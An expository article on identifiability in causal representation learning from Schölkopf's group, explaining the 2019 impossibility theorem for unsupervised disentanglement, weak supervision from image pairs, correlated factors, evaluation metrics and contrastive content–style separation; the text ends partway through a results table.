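# Identifiability in causal representation learning: the work of Bernhard Schölkopf's group

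## What identifiability means, and the 2019 impossibility theorem

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images, the variables that produced the data and the causal relations among them. An image file stores only pixel values, so a learning system has to infer variables such as an object's position and colour. A model can reproduce its training images perfectly and still infer the wrong variables, so the error may not show in its output. Bernhard Schölkopf's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, with collaborators at ETH Zurich, Google, Cambridge and elsewhere, has studied under what conditions a learner can recover the right variables.

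A simple example is a collection of images that each show one object on a black background. The images differ only in the object's horizontal position and colour, each described by a number between 0 and 1. Position and colour are the latent factors, the unobserved variables that help generate the data. An unknown function, called the mixing function, turns each pair of factor values into an image. A neural network called an encoder works in the opposite direction and computes a vector of numbers from each image, called its representation. The representation is disentangled if each latent factor affects only its own coordinate of the vector. For example, moving the object sideways might change the first number but not the second. If moving it changes both numbers, the representation is entangled.

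Latent factors are identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines them up to a specified set of harmless ambiguities. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) makes this precise by comparing models, each consisting of a mixing function and a distribution of latent factors. A class of models is identifiable if any two members that produce the same distribution of observations are equivalent. Equivalent models may differ in the order of the factors and in the scale of each factor, because the data determine neither. With images, for example, position may be in centimetres in one model and on a stretched scale in another. A model whose first coordinate mixes position with colour is not equivalent to the true one. The definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more images of the same kind cannot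 make unidentifiable factors identifiable.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For example, if a factory paints objects according to the shelf they are on, an arrow runs from position to colour. An intervention changes the mechanism that sets one variable, and a perfect intervention cuts that variable off from its causes. Repainting the objects at random, regardless of shelf, is a perfect intervention on colour. The 2019 theorem concerns the simpler case in which the factors are statistically independent.

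### The theorem and its proof

Unsupervised learning uses the images without labels for position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled representation for arbitrary data. The seven authors worked at ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute and Google Research. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), supervised by Gunnar Rätsch and Schölkopf, Locatello credits Olivier Bachem of Google with the first sketch of the impossibility result; Locatello contributed to the final version and to the statement of the theorem. The awards page of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper as one of two Outstanding Papers for 2019. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent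 Systems called the prize the Best Paper Award in *MPI for Intelligent Systems Scientists among the winning team* (2019).

Theorem 1 applies to two or more independent latent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), whose joint density is the product of their individual densities. For any such z, infinitely many invertible functions f map the range of the factors to itself so that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere. A change in any single original factor therefore changes all of the transformed ones.

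The proof builds f explicitly.

1. Replace the value of each factor by its cumulative probability, the fraction of cases in which the factor takes a smaller value. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply to each number the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians. Both steps treat every factor separately, so nothing has mixed yet.
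3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection) that has no zero entries. The joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so this leaves the distribution unchanged. Every new coordinate, however, now draws on every old one.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, coordinate by coordinate, which restores the original distribution.

The theorem applies widely because its proof goes through Gaussians. A rotation can change a uniform distribution on a square, since the corners would stick out, but it leaves the distribution's Gaussian counterpart unchanged. For the third step, Locatello and colleagues use a family of reflections with one adjustable number α between 0 and 0.5, and each choice of α gives a different f.

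Suppose position and colour are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so step 1 leaves them unchanged. With α = 0.2, the matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends a pair of Gaussian values (g₁, g₂) to (0.6g₁ − 0.8g₂, −0.8g₁ − 0.6g₂). The table shows an object that starts with position and colour both at 0.5, then moves sideways without changing colour.

| Stage | Before the move | After the move |
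|---|---|---|
| Position and colour | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.50) |
| Gaussian values | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After the matrix | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Alternative factors | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.73, 0.21) |

The exact position after the move is Φ(1), or 0.8413. Moving one original factor changed both alternative factors. Because this matrix is its own inverse, the same calculation works in reverse. Moving only the first alternative factor from 0.50 to 0.84 changes position to 0.73 and colour to 0.21. Someone who regarded the alternative factors as the real ones would therefore find position and colour entangled.

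The alternative model draws a pair of alternative factors uniformly from the square, converts it to a position and a colour with the inverse of f, and renders the image with the original mixing function. It produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original model. An unsupervised method receives only the images, so it must compute the same representation whichever model produced them. If that representation is disentangled with respect to position and colour, it is entangled with respect to the alternative factors.

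### Earlier results, and the reach of the theorem

Researchers in signal processing had run into this problem twenty years earlier. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from mixtures of them. The standard example is a party where several microphones each record a blend of several voices. When the mixing is linear, the sources are identifiable up to order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. This restriction has the same cause as step 3 above, because rotating independent standard Gaussians doesn't change their distribution, so the rotation can't be detected from the data.

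In nonlinear ICA, an unknown nonlinear function mixes the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then not enough to determine the sources. Gresele and colleagues review two ways of building false solutions. The first, the Darmois construction, replaces the first observed coordinate by its cumulative probability, then the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The outputs are independent and uniform whatever the data, even if the true sources depended on one another, but in general they are still mixtures of the true sources. The second construction takes a correct solution and applies a transformation that preserves the distribution of the sources, as the function f of Theorem 1 does.

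Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this history and say their result may not surprise readers who know it. They say the new part is the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other, by the definition of disentanglement that machine learning researchers then used. The older results implied that independence was too weak a criterion, and the 2019 theorem applied this point directly to the independent priors that the leading unsupervised methods relied on.

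The theorem is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. It is proved only for independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent ones. More importantly, it concerns arbitrary generative models. It shows that rival descriptions exist for every data set of this kind, but not whether a given method will find the description people want on a given data set. In the example, each factor of the rival mixing function shifts and recolours the object at once, so a method that favours simpler functions might well avoid it. Such a preference is an inductive bias, an assumption in a model or method that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases on both the model, so that it selects particular solutions, and the data, so that those solutions match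 the process that generated the data. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the biases of existing methods achieve disentanglement.

### Restricting the mixing function

Later work gets around the theorem in two ways. Some methods add information to the data, such as pairs of related images or the effects of interventions. Others keep the data as they are and restrict which mixing functions are allowed, as Gresele and colleagues did in 2021 with independent mechanism analysis.

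They began from a principle in causal inference, that the modules of a causal process do not inform or influence one another, and applied it inside the mixing function. At any point, nudging one latent factor moves the observation in some direction. Gresele and colleagues require that the directions belonging to different factors be perpendicular. In mathematical terms these directions are the columns of the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the mixing function m, and the requirement reads

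log |det J| = Σᵢ log ‖∂m/∂zᵢ‖.

The left side measures the volume of the box that the columns span, and the right side measures the product of the box's edge lengths. The two are equal only if the edges meet at right angles. This condition is motivated by the fact that directions chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. The average gap between the two sides gives a score, which is zero for an orthogonal mixing function and positive otherwise. The score correctly stays the same when the factors are reordered or rescaled.

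The condition can detect the alternative model in the worked example. Suppose the mixing function is trivial, so that the observation consists of the position and the colour themselves. The effects of the two factors are then perpendicular everywhere. In the alternative model they are perpendicular at the centre of the square, but meet at about 98 degrees at the alternative factor values (0.84, 0.50). Gresele and colleagues prove more generally that the rotated alternative has a positive score if the mixing function preserves angles and at least one non-Gaussian factor has an axis that the rotation does not carry onto another axis. They also prove that Darmois solutions have a positive score whenever at least two of the observed coordinates depend on each other. In simulations with two factors, the Darmois solutions they learned for 1,000 random mixing functions all scored clearly above zero.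 In simulations with five and seven factors, models trained without the score as a penalty fitted the data well but often had the wrong factors, and adding the penalty improved recovery.

None of this amounts to identifiability, and Gresele and colleagues state that they "do not present a full identifiability result". In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, a note from the same department, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) explain that excluding the known counterexamples is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient, because others may exist. They refute a 2021 theorem by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, which held that factors are identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. Their counterexample starts with two factors distributed uniformly on a square and rotates each point inside a central disc by an angle that depends on its distance from the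 centre. The new factors are still uniform over the whole square, but they are mixtures of the old ones.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, published in June 2026, turned orthogonality into a full identifiability result. Their conditions are these. The mixing function is invertible and real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. It stays well behaved up to the ends of each factor's range, after a suitable rescaling of the factors and possibly a rotation. The effects of different factors are perpendicular at every point. A further clause concerns pairs of models. At each point an orthogonal matrix relates the directions in which one model's factors act to those of the other; if, at some point, this matrix has no variation of any order along each factor separately, it must have none when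 several factors vary together. Given all this, the factors are identifiable up to order and rescaling in either of two cases:

- the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian;
- the factors may depend on each other, but their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur.

The second case uses nearly the same condition that alone failed to exclude the swirl, but here the other conditions exclude it. The swirl shears the inside of the disc, which destroys orthogonality, and it cannot be real-analytic because it twists the inside while leaving everything outside fixed.

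The proof compares two models that fit the same data, after rescaling so that the factors of each fill a cube. The map from one cube to the other can stretch each coordinate, which is harmless, and apply an orthogonal matrix, which might mix the coordinates. Since the map must send faces to faces and edges to edges, the matrix can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs along each edge. Edges in every direction meet at a corner, so at that point the matrix does not vary along any single coordinate. The pairwise clause rules out joint variation there too, and analyticity extends the result from the corner to the whole cube, so the matrix is the same everywhere and does not mix the coordinates.

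The 2026 result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. For every model with independent factors that meets the 2026 conditions, Theorem 1 still guarantees infinitely many entangled alternatives that generate the same data, but the conditions exclude them. The alternative in the worked example, for instance, has no single limit at the corner (1, 1): as the original factors approach it, the alternative factors tend to (0, 0) along one path and to (1, 0) along another. Where the factors depend on each other, Theorem 1 as proved does not apply, so the 2026 result cannot contradict it there. The 2026 result therefore supplies an inductive bias of the sort that Locatello and colleagues had asked for. It requires training to enforce orthogonality and the true mixing function to be orthogonal. Simon and colleagues write that their assumption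 "shifts the inductive bias" from the independence of the factors to the independence of their effects.

The pairwise clause is the most questionable part. After the swirl, Wang and Jordan repaired their theorem with an assumption about how two alternative representations relate, and Ghosh and colleagues objected that it was unclear what this meant for the process that generates the data. The same objection seems to apply here. Simon and colleagues anticipate it, arguing that imposing the clause on the whole class of models amounts to a condition on each model. But a condition on pairs determines which collections of functions can form a class, so it cannot be used to check whether a single mixing function qualifies on its own.

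The factors people care about may not have perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, so they do not ask anyone to verify it in a data set. The running example suggests that this definition can exclude quite ordinary factors. Suppose colour means the brightness of the object's paint. Under even lighting, position and paint have perpendicular effects, because brighter paint brightens all of the object's pixels, whereas a small step to the right brightens the pixels on one edge and darkens those on the other, so the overlap between the two effects cancels. If a lamp is placed on the left, a step to the right also dims the entire object, as darker paint would, so the effects are no longer perpendicular and the theorem does not cover this pair. Position and apparent brightness still have perpendicular effects, but the theorem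 does not cover them either. They fail its remaining condition because an object far from the lamp can never look as bright as the brightest object near it.

The experiments support the result where its assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors and orthogonal mixing functions. Models trained without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Adding the constraint made recovery much better and often nearly perfect, for dependent factors as well as independent ones. They also ran a test on images with variational autoencoders, the networks most often used for unsupervised disentanglement. These networks encode each image as a small cloud of points whose axes normally line up with the coordinates, and earlier theory had shown that this alignment favours orthogonal effects. When Simon and colleagues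 allowed clouds of any shape, a standard disentanglement score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a data set of simple three-dimensional scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on one of flat shapes. Orthogonality therefore appears to be part of why these networks work, although 0.19 is a poor score even with the alignment in place. They say that enforcing orthogonality efficiently on high-dimensional data is an open problem.

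## Experiments on unsupervised models, and learning from pairs of images

To find out whether existing unsupervised methods have suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues tested six of them in their 2019 paper, all kinds of variational autoencoder. For each image, the encoder of such a network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate, which together define a Gaussian cloud. A second network, the decoder, takes a random point from the cloud and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises

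E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution q(z|x) and a fixed distribution p(z), usually independent standard Gaussians. The ordinary variational autoencoder sets β to 1, and the beta-VAE sets it higher. Averaged over all images, the KL divergence equals the information the code carries about the image plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and p(z). A larger β therefore limits the information and pushes the coordinates towards independence. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise only the dependence between coordinates, the two versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlations between them, and AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes the limit on information during training. Since independence alone does not determine the true factors, these methods need some other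 bias to recover them.

### The 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as a network's starting weights. All the networks had the same convolutional architecture and represented each image with ten coordinates. The data sets included flat shapes, simple three-dimensional scenes, cars and small toys, and versions of the flat shapes with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The researchers knew the true factors behind every image but used them only after training, to score the representations.

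They scored each model with six metrics. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed across a batch of images and test whether a simple classifier can identify that factor from the representations. The Mutual Information Gap measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about a factor than the second most informative one, as a share of the factor's entropy. The SAP score makes a similar comparison using prediction errors, and Modularity measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor. DCI Disentanglement, which later studies use most, trains decision trees to predict the factors and records how heavily the trees rely on each coordinate. A coordinate that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and one that is equally useful for all of them scores 0.

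As the penalty grew, points drawn at random from the clouds generally became less correlated across coordinates, as intended. But in practice people use the centre of the cloud as the representation, and for several methods the centres became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the centres directly.

No method was consistently better than the others. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A good run with a badly chosen penalty often beat a bad run with a well-chosen one.

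Users cannot pick out the good runs by their disentanglement scores, because computing a score requires the true factors, which an unsupervised learner does not have. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, but found no clear relation to the scores. They then tested whether good settings carry over from one case to another. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the method and penalty strength that scored best for one seed, retrained with another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well.

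| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Since ties count as successes, choosing at random would give at least 50%. Good settings therefore transferred well only to the data set and metric used to find them, where the labels were already available.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict the factors from the representation and divided the classifiers' accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled and that better ones might give a different result. They did not test other possible benefits, such as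 interpretability and fairness. They used mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors, a single architecture and only six penalty strengths per method, so a particular method might have done better with other settings.

An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added photographs of a robotic arm and a seventh metric, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models. It found that the metrics differ systematically, partly because they define disentanglement differently. For example, if two coordinates both store an object's position and nothing else, DCI Disentanglement gives each the maximum score because neither mixes factors, but the Mutual Information Gap for position is zero.

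### Learning from pairs

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues concluded that the field should make its use of supervision explicit, and suggested information about groups of related images as one promising form. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that pairs of images can provide enough supervision. The images in each pair share some latent factors and differ in others, but no labels indicate which. For example, between two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints will have moved and others will not.

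In their model, nature draws a value for each of d factors and renders the first image. It then picks k factors at random, draws new values for them, and renders the second image with the same mixing function. The theorem assumes that:

- the factors are continuous and independent;
- the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- the same number k of factors changes in every pair, and the learner knows k;
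- for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs have some chance of sharing that factor and no other.

Given unlimited pairs, any model that obeys these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to order and rescaling.

The worked example from the previous section shows why. Suppose that exactly one of position and colour changes in each pair. An object that moves from position 0.50 to 0.84 keeps its colour, so the pair fits the true model. In the rotated description, the same move changes both factors, from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.73, 0.21), which the assumptions forbid. The rotated model also generates pairs that never occur in the data, because a change in one of its factors alters both position and colour. The two models produce the same distribution of single images but different distributions of pairs.

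With more factors, the argument compares two kinds of pair. If a coordinate has the same value for both images in every pair that shares a certain set of factors, it cannot depend on any factor outside that set, because a newly drawn continuous value almost certainly differs from the old one. If the coordinate also stays the same in pairs that share a different set, and the two sets have only position in common, it can depend only on position. The last assumption provides such an overlap for every factor.

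This assumption is stricter than it looks, because two sets of unchanged factors can overlap in a single factor only if at least (d − 1)/2 of the d factors change in each pair, or three out of seven. With more than three factors, the theorem as stated therefore does not cover pairs that differ in only one. The argument seems to extend to such pairs if one compares more than two kinds of pair at once.

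### The Ada-GVAE algorithm

Locatello and colleagues modified the beta-VAE to apply this idea. Their main algorithm, Ada-GVAE (adaptive group variational autoencoder), does not require k as an input. It processes each pair as follows.

1. The encoder computes a Gaussian cloud for each image, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate.
2. For each coordinate i, the algorithm computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence δᵢ between the two images' Gaussians.
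3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ), and treats coordinates with δᵢ below τ as shared.
4. For each shared coordinate, it replaces both Gaussians by one whose mean and variance are the averages of the originals. It leaves the other coordinates alone.
5. The decoder reconstructs both images from the resulting codes, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus the usual penalty.

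For example, divergences of 0.1, 4.0 and 0.3 give a threshold of 2.05, so the algorithm averages the first and third coordinates. An averaged coordinate has the same value for both images, so the network has to encode their differences in the remaining coordinates.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. If one factor changes a lot and another only slightly, the divergence for the small change can fall below the threshold, and the algorithm will treat that factor as shared. Locatello and colleagues state that the threshold always gives the right number of changes if the encoder is disentangled, which therefore seems too strong.

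### Results with pairs

The experiments compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets, including the robot photographs. There were four kinds of weakly supervised model: Ada-GVAE, a variant with a different averaging rule, and the two older methods they build on, which require information about which factors a pair shares. When the number of changed factors varied at random from pair to pair, Ada-GVAE and its variant consistently outperformed all six unsupervised methods. They mostly worked best with β = 1, without the extra pressure towards independence that the beta-VAE relies on. Ada-GVAE also did better when fewer factors changed. Specifying exactly which factor had changed generally improved the older methods' results when only that factor had changed, but their performance dropped when others had changed too.

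Pairs also let Locatello and colleagues choose models without labels, by picking those that reconstructed the pairs best. These models were competitive with unsupervised models, even when the researchers used the true factors to pick the best unsupervised ones. Reconstruction error is informative here because a model that averages the wrong coordinates loses details it needs to rebuild the two images.

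They then tested whether the representations were useful. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise a factor such as shape from images in which another factor never varied, for instance images of only red objects, and was then tested on objects of every other colour. Its accuracy was lower than on ordinary test images but well above a naive guess, and more disentangled representations tended to do better. Models with lower reconstruction error also tended to give fairer predictions, meaning predictions that depended less on a sensitive factor the classifier had not observed. On visual puzzles modelled on Raven's progressive matrices, the representations helped when there were few training examples.

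These results are more encouraging than those of 2019, but much of the evidence is correlations among trained models. A model that reconstructs pairs well may keep more information about the images, which would help a classifier whether or not the factors were separated. The 2019 study raised the same doubt about its own accuracy results.

The pairs were also artificial. The researchers knew the factors behind every image, chose which ones to resample and took the matching images from the data set, so the others stayed exactly the same. In real video, every joint of a robot might move a little between frames. Simon and colleagues add that such side information is not always available, which is one reason they prefer to restrict the mixing function.

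### When the factors are correlated

All these experiments used independent factors, but real factors often depend on each other. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, though a tall person can have short ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020), a study from Schölkopf's department and several partners, examined how the same methods behave when factors are correlated.

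They first proved that dependent factors make the problem worse. The 2019 theorem shows that entangled models can fit data from independent factors as well as the disentangled model can. But if the true factors are dependent and the model assumes independent coordinates, a disentangled model cannot fit the data perfectly. If its coordinates were height and foot length, for example, it would draw them independently and produce too many tall people with short feet. Only an entangled model can match the true distribution, so training to fit the data works against disentanglement.

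Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 unsupervised models on data in which they correlated one pair of factors to varying degrees. On the simple three-dimensional scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. The average entanglement score of this pair rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. Many of the models used one coordinate for the trend of size and angle growing together, and another for deviations from it. The effect was smaller on the flat shapes, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and on the robot images, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard metrics computed over all factors could miss the problem, since the other factors were still well separated.

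Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement with 100 labelled images. They used these to fit a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the true factors, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. The method works less well if the entanglement spreads over more than two coordinates, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order.

Training on pairs of images worked better still. The researchers used the 2020 algorithm on pairs that differed in one factor, and drew the new values in a way that preserved the correlation. Disentanglement improved greatly and was often perfect, even under the strongest correlation. The 2020 theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes independence. But the central step of its argument, that an unchanged coordinate cannot depend on a changed factor, does not seem to need independence, which may explain the result. Correlation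 remains a problem for methods without such pairs, and *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) still describes disentangling correlated variables as relatively underexplored.

### Measuring recovery

These findings all depend on metrics, which can be wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested several metrics on encoders they had built by hand so that they would know the correct scores in advance. One was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is common in work on identifiability. It matches each factor with a different coordinate to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages those correlations.

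When the factors themselves are strongly correlated, an entangled encoder can get almost the same MCC as a disentangled one. If height and foot length are almost interchangeable, for example, any mixture of the two correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of an entangled encoder approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect. DCI Disentanglement has the opposite problem. It gives entangled encoders scores near zero, even if they preserve all the information. Because correlation tends to lower DCI scores, the perfect scores that Träuble and colleagues obtained with pairs are more credible.

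MCC also counts only matched factors, so an encoder that keeps one factor and discards the rest still scores 1. With few samples, even noise can score well. An encoder that output random numbers scored 0.83 when there were only twice as many samples as coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend using far more samples than coordinates and always reporting the score of a random encoder for comparison. The 2019 study used ten coordinates and thousands of samples, so it avoids this problem. However, its models had more coordinates than factors, and in the 2026 tests a large surplus inflated the DCI score of an entangled encoder, from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten per factor. The encoders in these tests were artificial, so it is not yet clear how often the same problems occur with trained networks.

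Researchers can also assess a representation without knowing the true factors by retraining the model and checking whether the result is the same. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this agreement between runs statistical identifiability. They use structural identifiability to mean agreement with the factors that generated the data, which two runs can lack even if they agree perfectly with each other.

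Nelson and colleagues' main theorem concerns networks whose final output is the same after every training run, as when two autoencoders both learn the best possible reconstruction. If the part of the network that follows the representation roughly preserves small distances, the representations from two runs agree approximately, up to a shift and a rotation or reflection. The closer that part comes to preserving distances exactly, the smaller the error. They then use linear independent component analysis to remove most of the remaining rotation.

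The experiments measured disagreement between separately trained models as the average distance between matching representations, relative to the size of the whole space. For two small Pythia language models, the distance was 0.219 after only reordering and flipping coordinates, and 0.150 after also rotating the space to get the best match. For two image classifiers, rotation reduced it from 0.382 to 0.206. A good part of the disagreement was therefore a rotation, the same kind of ambiguity that the 2019 proof exploits. Independent component analysis, which never compares the two models, achieved 25% of the possible improvement for the language models, 40% for the classifiers and nearly 60% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

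Going from agreement to correctness also requires independent, non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and a mixing function that roughly preserves distances. The last assumption resembles the orthogonality condition in the previous section but is stronger, since the effects of different factors must be similar in size as well as nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to check, so they tested the consequences by applying independent component analysis to ordinary autoencoders on four image data sets. The average modularity score, which is highest when each coordinate encodes only one factor, rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On the robot photographs it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, while β-TCVAE reached 0.51. They also used the true factors to choose among their trained models, following an earlier protocol meant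 to show each method at its best. The experiment therefore shows that a simple unsupervised method can find good representations, but leaves open the question from 2019 of how to recognise them without labels.

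## Separating content from style with data augmentation

Data augmentation can create pairs of related images from a single photograph, without a video or a simulator, by randomly cropping it, flipping it or distorting its colours. Each altered version is called a view. In self-supervised learning, an encoder computes a code for each view and is trained, without labels, to make the codes for two views of the same image similar.

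An encoder can meet this objective perfectly by giving every image the same code, a useless solution called collapse. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR, prevent collapse by also pushing apart the codes of different images. Barlow Twins instead discourages correlations between the coordinates of the code, and other methods rely on details of the network and its training.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked which latent factors these already successful methods recover. The 2020 theorem on pairs of images does not apply, because it requires that any one factor can be the only thing two pairs have in common. Cropping and recolouring, for example, never change what the object is, so some factors stay the same in every pair.

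### Content, style and blocks

Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the latent factors into content c, which stays the same across all views, and style s, which may change. The mixing function m generates the original image as x = m(c, s) and the other view as x̃ = m(c, s̃). For each pair, s̃ differs from s in a random subset of the style factors. This models augmentations that change only some style factors, such as colour distortion, which doesn't affect an object's position, or a flip, which doesn't affect its colour.

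The factors may depend on one another. In the factory that paints objects according to their shelf, position influences colour. If augmentation recolours the images, position is content and colour is style, and each new view shows how the same object on the same shelf would have looked in different paint. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore interpret augmentation causally, with content influencing style but not the reverse. However, their proofs use only the fact that content stays the same, not the direction of this influence.

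An encoder block-identifies the content if its code equals h(c) for some invertible function h. The code then holds all the information about the content and no other information about the image. Suppose position p and size q are content and colour r is style. The code (p + q, p − q) is entangled, but it block-identifies the content because the two numbers together determine p and q. The code (p, q + r) fails because it also depends on colour. Block-identification is a weaker goal than disentanglement, but it is the most that can be achieved with such pairs of views without further assumptions. Position and size never change between views, so comparing views cannot separate them.

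### The theorems

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove three results. A generative model with the same structure as the process that generated the data block-identifies the content if it reproduces the distribution of pairs (Theorem 4.2). An invertible encoder block-identifies the content if a block of its coordinates, equal in number to the content factors, has the same values for both members of every pair (Theorem 4.3). These first two results are hard to apply to photographs because such generative models scale poorly and commonly used encoders are not invertible.

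Theorem 4.4 drops the requirement of invertibility. The encoder g maps each image to n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content factors, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the codes of two views. H is the differential entropy of the codes, which is higher the more evenly they spread out. The theorem assumes that:

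- the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- the factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere;
- every style factor belongs to some subset that has a chance of changing, and the new values of that subset can fall anywhere in a small region around the old ones.

The last assumption excludes style factors that always change together in a fixed way. If every edit raised hue and brightness by equal amounts, the difference between them would never change, and the encoder could treat that difference as content.

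Under these assumptions, any smooth encoder that minimises the loss block-identifies the content. The proof runs as follows.

1. The loss cannot fall below zero. Squared distances are never negative, and codes confined to a unit cube have an entropy of at most zero, which they reach only if they are uniform.
2. Some encoder reaches zero. It recovers the content with the inverse of the mixing function, then makes it uniform with the Darmois construction, which served earlier to build false solutions in nonlinear ICA. Two views share their content, so their codes match.
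3. Any other encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also give matching codes to both views and spread its codes uniformly.
4. Suppose the code of such an encoder depended on a style factor, such as colour. Because the encoder is smooth, the code would keep changing over some small range of colours. Some pairs have two different colours from that range, so their codes would differ, which contradicts step 3.
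5. The code is therefore a function of the content alone, and this function must be invertible. With one content factor, a smooth function that rose and then fell would have a turning point, where codes would pile up and no longer be uniform. For several factors, the proof uses a result by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues.

Matching the views removes the style, and maximising the entropy makes the encoder keep all of the content.

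### From the theorem to contrastive learning

SimCLR does not compute an entropy. It uses a loss called InfoNCE, which trains the encoder to pick out the matching view from a batch of K candidates. If squared distance measures how dissimilar two codes are, and the scaling constant known as the temperature is 1, the loss for image i is

‖g(xᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ)‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖g(xᵢ) − g(x̃ⱼ)‖²).

The first term is the distance in Theorem 4.4. The second is large when many codes lie close to the code of image i, so it estimates the logarithm of the density of codes there. The average log density is minus the entropy, so InfoNCE approximates the loss in the theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that the second term becomes an entropy estimator as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

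The guarantee therefore holds for unlimited data, unlimited candidates and an encoder at the global minimum. Real training uses finite batches and may stop at a worse solution.

Even when the loss is at its minimum, the code may represent the content in a form that is hard to use, because h can be any invertible function. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, studied when contrastive learning preserves distances between latent points. In their model, it does so if a view can fall anywhere in the latent space, whatever the original image. If some factors stay fixed, an encoder that distorts distances can reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. Content is fixed by definition, so the content and style model never meets the condition for preserving distances. A simple classifier might then struggle to use information that the code contains.

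### Simulations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested Theorem 4.4 on simulated data with five content and five style factors, mixed by a random neural network. They trained an encoder with five outputs using the InfoNCE loss and batches of 6,144, then used a flexible regression to predict the true factors from its outputs. The table gives R², the share of variance the regression explained.

| Simulated data | Content | Style |
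|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, all style factors change | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
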